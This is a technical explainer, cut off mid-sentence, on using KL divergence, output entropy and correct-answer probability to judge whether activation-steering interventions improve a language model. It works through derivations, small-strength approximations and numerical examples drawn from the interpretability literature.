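# Using KL divergence, output entropy and correct-answer probability to tell whether an activation intervention improves a language model or only disturbs it

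## What do the three measurements record, and why take them together?

An activation intervention changes a language model's internal activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Usually, a researcher picks one layer, multiplies a fixed vector, called the steering vector, by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the model's internal state at that layer. Researchers have tried this to reduce flattery and invented facts, to change when a model refuses a request, and to raise scores on reasoning problems. It takes no training and little computation. But almost any vector changes the output once the strength is high enough, so a changed output is not evidence that the vector has helped.

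Three measurements of a model's output help show whether an intervention improves the model or only disturbs it. KL divergence measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the unmodified model. Entropy measures how spread out the predictions are, and correct-answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Researchers usually also report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. These interventions require access to a model's activations, and most of the published evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current systems.

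### From the residual stream to a probability

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. As Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the architecture, a transformer turns each token into a vector, and this vector starts the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream's current value, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer the model decodes the vector at the final position into a prediction. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, write this step as a matrix multiplication followed by the softmax function:

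z = Eh, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here h is the final vector, E is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the entries of z are the logits, one score per token. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the middle logit rises by 1, the probabilities become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. Adding 1 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between logits.

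The intervention replaces the residual stream h at some layer with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the strength, in the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. At α = 0 the model is unmodified, and a negative α pushes the other way. If the addition came after the last layer, the logits would simply shift by αEv (normalisation aside). Researchers mostly intervene near the middle of the network, though, and every later layer then works on the altered vector. Nobody can read the effect off v itself. One runs the model on the same prompt with and without the vector, the procedure that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sets out step by step, and compares the two next-token distributions, P without the intervention and P_α with it.

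### Where the vector comes from

Most steering vectors are differences of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions with two options and wrote each one out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour they wanted and once ending in the other letter. They recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted one recording from the other, and averaged over all the pairs:

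v = (1/N) Σ_i [h(positive prompt i) − h(negative prompt i)]

The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair, which gave a noisier vector. The averaged version remains a common default, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as the simpler and better-supported choice.

The main alternative keeps the individual differences and applies principal component analysis to them, as *Representation Engineering* (2023) does. The vector v is then the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. Standard software returns this component with length 1 and an arbitrary sign. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, therefore rescaled it to the typical length of the model's own activations.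 They also had trouble choosing negative prompts, since "bad reasoning" has no obvious example. They tried questions that the model had got wrong and strings of 75 random characters.

Papers measure the strength of an intervention, α, in different units. Højer and colleagues rescaled their vectors, so α = 1 adds a vector about as long as the activation itself. They swept α from −1 to 1, or from −3 to 3 on their largest model. Li and colleagues measured α in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction and settled on values of 15 and 20. Values of α therefore can't be compared directly between these papers, which is one practical reason to describe an intervention by its effect on the output.

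### The definitions, worked on one question

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", the correct answer is Canberra, and the candidate set (the list of permitted answers) has four members. The table gives invented probabilities for an unmodified model and for the same model under three interventions.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | KL from unmodified | Entropy | Top answer |
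|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.194 | tie |
| Intervention A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.331 | 0.940 | right |
| Intervention B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.331 | 0.940 | wrong |
| Intervention C | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 1.187 | right |

**KL divergence** is the average, under the unmodified distribution, of the log ratio between the two probabilities:

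KL(P‖P_α) = Σ_x P(x) log( P(x) / P_α(x) )

For intervention A, Canberra contributes 0.4 × log(0.4/0.7) = −0.224 and Sydney contributes 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.555. The probabilities of Melbourne and Perth are unchanged, so they contribute nothing, and the total is 0.331 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives a different value, KL(P_α‖P) = 0.253. Højer and colleagues use the order in the formula above, while Stoehr and colleagues use the reverse, so their values are not directly comparable.

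KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. Computed values can still be negative when the distributions are nearly equal, as they are at small intervention strengths. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a nearly lossless compressed copy of itself. The standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, understated the mean KL by 19 percent and returned negative values for 30 percent of tokens.

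**Entropy** is H(P_α) = −Σ_x P_α(x) log P_α(x). With four candidate answers, it ranges from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to log 4 ≈ 1.386, when all four are equally likely.

**Correct-answer probability** is the probability the model gives the right answer, averaged over questions. Here it is 0.40 for the unmodified model, then 0.70, 0.10 and 0.45. Højer and colleagues restrict the candidates to the set of all answers in the dataset. Their formula refers to the "predicted" answer, which taken literally would measure confidence, but their text makes clear that they mean the correct answer.

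**Accuracy** is the share of questions on which the most probable candidate answer is correct. A model scores 100 percent whether it gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on every question or 0.99.

### What each measurement leaves out

Interventions A and B have exactly the same KL divergence and output entropy, but A nearly doubled the probability of the correct answer, while B cut it to a quarter. Neither formula has a term for which answer is correct, so no refinement of either will distinguish the two cases.

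For KL, the clearest evidence that this matters in practice comes from quantised models, copies whose weights someone has stored in fewer bits to save memory. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, compared 28 quantised versions of one 35-billion-parameter model with the original. Over all 28, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original the correlation was 0.00. Their explanation is a piece of bookkeeping. Let V be the number of questions, out of N, on which the copy and the original differ in correctness, and f the fraction of those differences that are improvements. Then

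new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N

With 100 questions and V = 10, the score rises by 4 points if f is 0.7 and falls by 4 if f is 0.3. Among those 17 versions, KL correlated strongly with V (0.94) but only weakly with f, and its relation to f varied with the task. Steering may well have a higher f than quantisation, because a steering vector is designed to produce a particular effect, but KL alone still would not show the difference.

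A very large KL can still rule an intervention out. In a small sample of attempts to steer a model from one answer to another, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found that all seven successes had a KL below 12. A low KL was far from sufficient, though, because twelve attempts scored as failures were also below that threshold. Three of those twelve had produced a correct output that the scoring missed.

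Entropy can mislead about whether a model knows an answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly, reworded the prompt slightly, and collected the cases where the answer became wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and instruction tuning made the problem worse. High entropy is not a reliable sign of ignorance either. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) sampled 200 answers to each question and found that their entropy had some predictive value, but larger models could solve a programming problem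 in many different correct ways, which also raises entropy.

Accuracy has the opposite fault, since it depends on little besides whether the answer is right. Interventions A and C both score as correct, though C has barely changed the model and A has rearranged its prediction. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of quantising models. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong. The flips cancelled out because a model's wrong answers tend to have only a small lead over the second choice, so they change more easily, and a fair share of them change to the right option.

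Correct-answer probability captures some changes that accuracy misses, but its scale is uneven. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to the correct answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. An average over questions therefore gives most weight to those on which the model was already uncertain. Probability also can't fall below zero, so if the correct answer starts at 0.03, the measured harm from an intervention can't exceed 0.03.

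### Where the practice came from

That floor caused problems in activation patching, a technique for finding which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023) illustrate the technique with an example in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run, but replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries some of the relevant information.

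The choice of measure for the movement affected the findings. The candidates were the probability of "Paris", the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", and the KL divergence from the Eiffel Tower run. Zhang and Nanda tested all three on a task with known answers, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Two components were known to work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda found both using logit difference or KL divergence, but missed one using probability because the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 before the patch and could hardly fall further. They recommended logit difference and called KL divergence reasonable.

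Logit difference has a weakness that matters for steering. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions will reduce its confidence in a wrong answer, and so look like an improvement. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) objected instead that a partial model's logit difference can lie above or below the full model's, and preferred KL, which counts any change from the full model's output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) still reports differences of logits or probabilities, partly because rounding made some of its KL values infinite. Heimersheim and Nanda advised computing several metrics, treating agreement as stronger evidence than any single metric, and trusting logit difference most when the metrics conflict.

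KL plays different roles in patching and steering. In patching, it is measured against the run that gives the right answer, so a small KL means success. In steering, it is measured against the unmodified model, which the researcher hopes to improve, so a KL of zero means the intervention had no effect on the output. Li and colleagues used KL in this second way in 2023, reporting it on ordinary web text to keep a truthfulness intervention from altering everything else. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering vectors only at a fixed KL on neutral sentences, but cautions that equal KL on those sentences need not mean equal disruption of the task. Panickssery and colleagues used correct-answer probability for a similar check, averaging it over a sample of general-knowledge questions to see whether their steering vectors did harm.

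In 2025, Højer and colleagues measured KL divergence, entropy and correct-answer probability together on models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, and predicted how each should change if an intervention worked. KL divergence should rise in proportion to the intervention's strength, and a sudden spike would suggest that the model had left its usual state. As accuracy rises, correct-answer probability should rise and entropy should fall, because probability concentrates on the correct answer. If entropy fell without a rise in accuracy, the intervention might be affecting the model in unintended ways.

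This expectation is sensible for a model that starts out undecided, as in the table, but it fails for one that starts out confidently wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two candidates, giving the right answer a probability of 0.1 and the wrong one 0.9. An intervention that moves these to 0.6 and 0.4 corrects the answer but also roughly doubles the entropy, from 0.325 to 0.673. Højer and colleagues themselves saw accuracy and entropy rise together on one of their tasks. So when the measurements disagree, the intervention may be at fault, or the expectation that they would agree may be wrong.

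## How are the three measurements related mathematically?

An activation intervention affects the output only through the logits, so we can use the change in the logits to compute the KL divergence, the entropy and the correct-answer probability, and to work out when the three should agree.

Suppose that an intervention of strength α moves the logits from z to z + αg. The vector g has one entry per token, and g_x is the rise in token x's logit per unit of strength. The softmax function then gives

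P_α(x) = exp(z_x + αg_x) / Σ_y exp(z_y + αg_y)

Dividing top and bottom by Σ_y exp(z_y) replaces each exp(z_x) with the original probability P(x):

P_α(x) = P(x) exp(αg_x) / E_P[exp(αg)]

where E_P is the average under P. In words, the intervention multiplies each probability by exp(αg_x), and the denominator rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Everything below follows from this line. As with the logits themselves, only the differences between the entries of g matter, and *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) builds this in from the start by subtracting the average from the logit change. The formula also holds within a candidate set of single-token answers, with P renormalised over the set.

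When an intervention acts inside a network, the logits rarely move in a straight line as α grows. The KL formula in the next part is still exact if αg stands for the total change in the logits. The formulas for rates of change are also exact if g stands for the logits' rate of change with respect to α at the current strength.

### KL divergence

Taking logs of the formula for P_α gives

log( P(x) / P_α(x) ) = log E_P[exp(αg)] − αg_x

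KL divergence is the average of this quantity under P:

KL(P‖P_α) = log E_P[exp(αg)] − αE_P[g]

For small α, the exponential inside the average is about 1 + αg + ½α²g². Using log(1 + u) ≈ u − ½u² and keeping terms up to α²,

log E_P[exp(αg)] ≈ αE_P[g] + ½α²( E_P[g²] − E_P[g]² )

The αE_P[g] terms cancel, and what remains is half of α² times the variance of g:

KL(P‖P_α) ≈ ½α²Var_P(g)

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe the same fact geometrically in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. The log of the softmax denominator is a convex function, and KL is the gap between that function and its tangent line at the starting point. Because the function is smooth, the gap at first grows as the square of the distance from that point.

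The reverse divergence, KL(P_α‖P), has the same leading term and differs only at order α³ and above. Papers vary in which direction they use, but the choice therefore hardly matters for weak interventions.

### Correct-answer probability and entropy

For the correct answer c, the formula for P_α gives

log P_α(c) = log P(c) + αg_c − log E_P[exp(αg)]

The derivative of the last term with respect to α is the average of g under the modified distribution P_α, so

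d log P_α(c)/dα = g_c − E[g]

with the mean taken under P_α. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the same identity one logit at a time. Raising the correct answer's logit is not enough. It has to rise by more than the average. Take four candidate answers with probabilities

P = (0.30 correct, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10)

and an intervention with g = (1, 2, 0, 0). The average of g is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, which is more than the correct answer's 1, so the correct answer loses probability although its logit rises. At α = 1 it has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20.

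Multiplying by P_α(c) turns the rate for the log into a rate for the probability itself. If ḡ is the average of g over the wrong answers, weighted by their probabilities, then

dP_α(c)/dα = P_α(c) (1 − P_α(c)) (g_c − ḡ)

The factor P_α(c)(1 − P_α(c)) is 0.25 when the correct answer has probability 0.5, but only 0.029 when it has probability 0.03. This causes the uneven scale that Heimersheim and Nanda warned about in activation patching.

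For entropy, the derivative of each probability is P_α(x)(g_x − E[g]). Differentiating −Σ P_α log P_α gives −Σ (dP_α/dα)(log P_α + 1), and the "+ 1" drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. What is left is a covariance under P_α:

dH/dα = −Cov(log P_α, g)

The covariance is positive when g tends to be larger for tokens that are already likely. So entropy falls when the intervention favours the likely tokens and rises when it favours the unlikely ones.

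Most papers that use the covariance formula study reinforcement learning, where the logits change because training updates the weights. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the formula as an approximation for any small logit change, and softmax converts logits to probabilities in the same way whatever changed them. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested the formula on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by comparing successive checkpoints from each model's training. Excluding one run that broke down, the formula predicted the correct sign of the entropy change in 42 of 44 comparisons, with an R² of 0.937.

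That success depends on using the actual logit change. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used each token's training signal instead and found only weak correlations with the entropy change, probably because the optimiser did not move the logits as the theory assumed. In steering, too, g must come from the logits of the two runs, not from the vector's intended effect.

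### What happens at small strengths

Near α = 0 the three results are:

- change in correct-answer probability ≈ αP(c)(g_c − E_P[g])
- change in entropy ≈ −αCov_P(log P, g)
- KL ≈ ½α²Var_P(g)

Correct-answer probability and entropy change in proportion to α, but KL changes in proportion to α². The table shows the four-answer example for an intervention that raises only the logit of the leading wrong answer, so g = (0, 1, 0, 0).

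| α | Correct-answer probability | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.312 | 1.293 | 0.0012 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 1.280 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.288 | 1.264 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.276 | 1.245 | 0.0049 |

Increasing α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the loss of correct-answer probability and the fall in entropy, while KL quadruples. At small strengths, reversing the sign of α turns the loss of correct-answer probability into a gain but leaves KL unchanged, so KL can't be used to distinguish a vector from its opposite.

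Højer and colleagues expected KL to rise in proportion to the strength of a well-behaved intervention. Close to zero that expectation is wrong. A curve that bends upwards there is what the mathematics predicts for any intervention, good or bad, and is no sign that the model has left its usual state. (At larger strengths the growth can become closer to linear.)

A low KL also leaves more room than one might think. The change in correct-answer probability is α times the covariance between g and an indicator of the correct answer, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. To leading order, then,

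|change in P(c)| ≤ √( 2 · KL · P(c)(1 − P(c)) )

If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.5, a KL divergence of only 0.01 allows that probability to rise or fall by about 7 percentage points. The corresponding limit on the change in entropy is √(2 · KL · Var_P(log P)).

### When the vector enters at an earlier layer

In practice the researcher chooses the steering vector v, not g, and the later layers turn αv into a change in the logits. For small α this map is nearly linear:

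g ≈ Jv

J is the Jacobian from that layer to the logits. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which logit i changes with entry j of the activation. If the researcher adds the vector at several token positions, v is all the copies stacked into one vector.

The variance of g can also be written with a matrix, since Var_P(g) = Σ P(x)g_x² − (Σ P(x)g_x)² = gᵀ(diag P − PPᵀ)g. Here diag P is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Substituting Jv for g gives

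KL(P‖P_α) ≈ ½α²vᵀJᵀ(diag P − PPᵀ)Jv

The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information of the softmax function, which measures how fast a distribution changes as its logits change. Multiplying it by Jᵀ and J gives the same measure for changes to the activations at the layer where the vector is added. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this form for steering at intermediate layers and uses it to choose the vector's direction.

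*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the α² term in KL is exact even though the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose the true logit change is αJv + ½α²q, where q comes from the curvature of the network. The variance of this change is α²Var_P(Jv) + α³Cov_P(Jv, q) plus smaller terms, so curvature affects KL only from the α³ term onward. It affects entropy and correct-answer probability from the α² term onward, because their leading terms are proportional to α.

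*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) checked both patterns by making small changes to the hidden states of trained language models. The log loss on the correct next token followed the linear prediction, and adding the quadratic term made almost no difference. KL from the model's unmodified output followed the quadratic form once the changes were large enough for the KL to be measurable.

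Using the formula doesn't require computing J. Running the model with a very small α, subtracting the original logits from the new ones and dividing by α gives Jv. The formula then predicts the KL divergence for other small values of α.

It also explains why the length of a steering vector poorly predicts its effect. On GPT-2 small, *FishBack* computed the matrix JᵀFJ exactly, where F is the Fisher information above. Its largest eigenvalue was tens of millions of times its smallest, and its effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that matter) was between 2 and 17 percent of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the effective rank was about 3 to 6 out of 4,096, though the approximation used there kept only 50 directions. Mudarisov and colleagues likewise found that pushes of equal length produced KLs that differed by orders of magnitude, depending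 on whether they pointed along sensitive or insensitive directions.

A researcher can turn the formula round and choose α to meet a KL budget ε. To leading order,

α ≈ √( 2ε / Var_P(Jv) )

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) uses a similar method for a vector that shortens a model's written reasoning. It sets ε at 0.001 and derives a limit on α from the length of Jv, with a correction for curvature. When the curvature is negligible, the limit is 2√ε/‖Jv‖.

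This version doesn't require P, because the variance of g can't exceed half its squared length under any distribution, but it is conservative. For example, a vector that raised all the logits in a 100,000-token vocabulary by 1 would have a ‖Jv‖ of 316 and a KL of zero. More realistically, much of the length of Jv may come from tokens that the model would almost never produce, and these contribute little to the variance.

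In the four-answer example, raising only the correct answer's logit by α = 0.847 lifts its probability from 0.30 to 0.50. The quadratic approximation gives a KL of 0.075 for this change, about 8 percent below the exact value of 0.082. For real networks, Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the error stays below a chosen fraction, but in their tests on small synthetic models the typical step was 239 times longer than that radius. The radius depends on worst-case constants and is too small to be useful in practice, so it is safer to measure the KL at the intervention strength actually used.

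### How much of the KL belongs to the correct answer?

KL mixes together two kinds of movement: probability passing between the correct answer and the rest, and probability passing from one wrong answer to another. An exact identity separates them. Write Q for the modified distribution, p_c and q_c for the correct answer's probability before and after, and P̂ and Q̂ for the distributions over wrong answers only, each rescaled to sum to 1. For a wrong answer x, P(x) = (1 − p_c)P̂(x) and Q(x) = (1 − q_c)Q̂(x), so

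log( P(x)/Q(x) ) = log( (1 − p_c)/(1 − q_c) ) + log( P̂(x)/Q̂(x) )

Averaging under P and adding the correct answer's own term, p_c log(p_c/q_c), gives

KL(P‖Q) = kl(p_c‖q_c) + (1 − p_c) KL(P̂‖Q̂)

where kl compares only "correct" with "not correct":

kl(p_c‖q_c) = p_c log(p_c/q_c) + (1 − p_c) log( (1 − p_c)/(1 − q_c) )

*Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Cui et al., 2022) derives this split for image classifiers, in work on training a small model to imitate a large one.

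Since KL(P̂‖Q̂) is never negative, a given change in correct-answer probability requires a KL divergence of at least kl(p_c‖q_c). An intervention reaches this minimum only if it keeps the relative probabilities of the wrong answers the same. The remainder, (1 − p_c)KL(P̂‖Q̂), comes from changes in those relative probabilities.

The table shows the split for the four-answer example and three modified versions of it. One raises the correct answer's probability to 0.50 and scales the others down in proportion. Another halves the temperature, which squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The third moves most of the probability to the answer that was originally least likely.

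| | Probabilities (correct answer first) | KL | Correct-answer part | Among wrong answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.280 |
| Correct answer raised | 0.50, 0.286, 0.143, 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0 | 1.171 |
| Temperature halved | 0.30, 0.533, 0.133, 0.033 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.076 | 1.078 |
| Collapse onto one answer | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 | 1.433 | 0.324 | 1.109 | 0.588 |

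Raising the correct answer's probability and halving the temperature have nearly the same KL, and both lower the entropy. But halving the temperature leaves the correct answer's probability unchanged, and all of its KL comes from probability moving among wrong answers. Someone who compared only KL and entropy might still prefer it, because it changes the model slightly less and makes it more confident.

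The collapse has a large KL and the lowest entropy of all. The correct-answer part of its KL, 0.324, is the largest in the table, but it comes from a fall in the correct answer's probability. The kl term is positive whether that probability rises or falls, so a comparison of q_c with p_c is needed to tell whether the change is progress.

Halving the temperature left the correct answer's probability at exactly 0.30 because of the numbers chosen for this example. In general, sharpening multiplies all the logits by a factor β. Liu and colleagues show that entropy then changes at the rate −β times the variance of the original logits, so it falls unless the answers are equally likely. They also point out that the length of the final normalised vector acts as such a factor. An intervention that only lengthens this vector makes the model more confident without changing its ranking of the answers.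 At the start of sharpening, log P(c) changes at the rate log P(c) + H(P). This rate is slightly positive in the example, so the correct answer's probability rises to about 0.305 before returning to 0.30.

The total KL divergence includes the KL divergence among the wrong answers, weighted by (1 − p_c). If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, this weight is only 0.05. The total can then be small even if the intervention has greatly changed how probability is divided among the wrong answers.

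That rearrangement may matter because the relative probabilities of wrong answers carry information. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a small image classifier reached 74.26 percent accuracy when it learned from the true labels and the large model's relative probabilities for the wrong classes, compared with 73.63 percent when it learned from the labels and the full KL divergence.

The split applies to each question separately. Computing kl from the average correct-answer probabilities before and after the intervention still gives a valid lower bound on the mean KL, but the bound may be very loose. If the probability rises by 0.2 on half the questions and falls by 0.2 on the other half, the average stays the same and the bound is zero, even though the probability changed on every question.

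An added vector will seldom reach the minimum KL, because it would have to change the logits of all the wrong tokens by the same amount. A vector with 4,096 entries has too few degrees of freedom to do that across 100,000 tokens.

Park and colleagues study the best that a vector can do when the target is a concept instead of an answer. After "He is my", a change from male to female should ideally move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Their version of the split is

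KL = m × (KL between male and female) + (KL among everything else)

where m is the total probability of the paired words. It holds exactly only if the odds within every pair are the same, so that "mother" is to "father" as "sister" is to "brother". Real models will satisfy that only approximately.

### Why entropy can rise as the answer improves

Entropy splits in the same way. With h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no choice, and R for the entropy among the wrong answers after rescaling,

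H(P) = h(p_c) + (1 − p_c)R

Suppose that the correct answer gains probability while the wrong answers keep their proportions, so that R is fixed. Then

dH/dp_c = log( (1 − p_c)/p_c ) − R

A gain in p_c of this kind raises entropy as long as p_c is below 1/(1 + e^R). When there is only one wrong answer, R is zero and the threshold is one half. With several plausible wrong answers the threshold is lower, such as 0.25 for three equally likely ones. Above one half, a gain of this kind always lowers entropy.

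In the example above, R is 0.956 and the threshold is 0.278. The correct answer started at 0.30, just past it, so raising it to 0.50 lowered the entropy. Now let the model begin with more confidence in a wrong answer:

P = (0.20 correct, 0.70, 0.06, 0.04)

Raising the correct answer's probability to 0.50 and scaling down the rest gives (0.50, 0.4375, 0.0375, 0.025). The model now answers correctly, but entropy has risen from 0.87 to 0.92. Entropy peaks at 0.95 when the correct answer's probability reaches the threshold of 0.387, then falls, returning to its starting value only when that probability reaches about 0.59. An intervention that stopped at 0.55 would therefore correct the answer but, judged by entropy alone, would still look as if it had made the model less certain.

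Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, reach an equivalent rule from the covariance formula. If only token k's logit rises, then g is 1 for that token and 0 for the others, and

dH/dα = −p_k(H + log p_k)

Entropy therefore rises when p_k is below e^(−H). The quantity e^H is an effective number of options, so e^(−H) is the probability each option would have if they were all equally likely. Raising a token's probability evens out the distribution if the token starts below this value and concentrates it if the token starts above.

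*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why entropy tends to collapse in reinforcement learning. Training rewards tokens that the model has sampled, and these are mostly tokens that were already likely. A steering vector does not come from such samples, so there is less reason to expect it to lower entropy.

When an intervention corrects a confidently wrong answer, entropy usually rises before it falls, and a modest improvement may leave it higher than it began. Average entropy across questions with different starting points can therefore rise or fall even when the intervention works.

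Many different responses may count as correct when the model writes out a solution, and the split then has one more part. With p₊ for the total probability of a correct response, the version given by Yu and colleagues is

H = h(p₊) + p₊H(among correct responses) + (1 − p₊)H(among wrong responses)

Entropy can fall because the model succeeds or fails more consistently, because it makes fewer kinds of mistake, or because it has fewer ways of being right. Yu and colleagues found the third change in every trained model for which they could report it. The effective number of distinct correct strategies fell to between 84 and just under 100 percent of its original value, even in models whose accuracy on competition-style mathematics had risen.

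## How do the measurements change as the intervention gets stronger?

The small-strength formulas describe only the start of each curve, and many interventions go well beyond it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) found that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what happens from zero to extreme strength in a simplified model, then compared the results with real models. Comparing curves from different models requires a common scale, which α alone doesn't provide.

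### A common scale for strength

The same strength α can have almost no effect on one model and overwhelm another. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) tried strengths of 20 to 23 on Falcon-7B but 3 to 4 on Mistral-7B, following ranges recommended in earlier work. One reason is that the norm of the residual stream vectors varies with depth and between model families.

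Length matters because each layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, which keeps the stream's direction and discards its length. If the stream and the added vector both doubled in length, the next layer would read the same input as before. What counts is the ratio

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖v‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream. This ratio is the relative strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses the average length of the unmodified stream at the chosen layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of each token's own activation and tests fractions from 0 to 1.

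Raj applied 56 interventions to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The rise in log loss on Wikipedia text followed relative strength more closely (rank correlation 0.819) than the drop in accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems did (0.572).

Even at equal relative strength, interventions can do different amounts of damage, because layers differ in how much disturbance degrades the output, and so do directions within a layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its added vectors by the length of the residual stream, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The outputs lost coherence at layer 24, and the paper attributes this to the 2.5-fold increase in force. But the stream was also 2.5 times longer, so the relative strength had not changed.

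### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues study a simplified model in which the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, such as uppercase and lowercase letters, and every prompt belongs to one concept. A token z follows prompts from its own concept with probability a_z and other prompts with a smaller probability b_z. The model stores one adjustable vector for each prompt and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. It has learned the training probabilities exactly. The steering vector is the usual difference between the mean vector of prompts that belong to the target concept and the mean vector of prompts that don't.

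No layers stand between this vector and the logits, so an intervention of strength α raises each token's logit by exactly αM(z), where

M(z) = (average of log p(z | prompt) over positive prompts) − (the same average over negative prompts)

M is the g of the previous section, simplified to depend on neither the strength nor the prompt. It equals log(a_z/b_z), which is positive, for tokens in the target concept, and it is zero or negative for all other tokens.

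As before, a token gains probability only while its logit rises faster than the average, that is, while its M is above the mean of M under P_α. As α grows, probability moves towards tokens with high M, so this mean rises. Once the mean exceeds a token's M, that token loses probability. The probability of most tokens therefore rises, peaks and falls. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability rises throughout, and those with the lowest, whose probability falls throughout.

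Tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability at lower strengths than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer a useful middle range of strengths, where the target tokens are still gaining probability but the output has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. The strength at which each token peaks also depends on the prompt, so no single strength α is best for every prompt.

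The correct answer's probability can peak in the same way. In the earlier four-answer example, the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and the others have 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose the vector raises the correct answer's logit by 1 per unit of strength, but raises the least likely answer's by 1.5.

| α | Correct-answer probability | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1.280 | 0 |
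| 0.5 | 0.379 | 1.312 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 1.274 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 1.061 | 0.674 |
| 4 | 0.286 | 0.660 | 2.249 |
| 8 | 0.052 | 0.205 | 6.151 |

The probability of the correct answer peaks at 0.47 when α is about 1.7, and by α = 4 it is below its starting value. Entropy rises slightly, then falls, and it keeps falling long after the probability of the correct answer has started to drop. KL divergence rises throughout, and its curve doesn't show which strength is best.

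The probability of a whole concept behaves differently. If F is the total probability of its tokens, then

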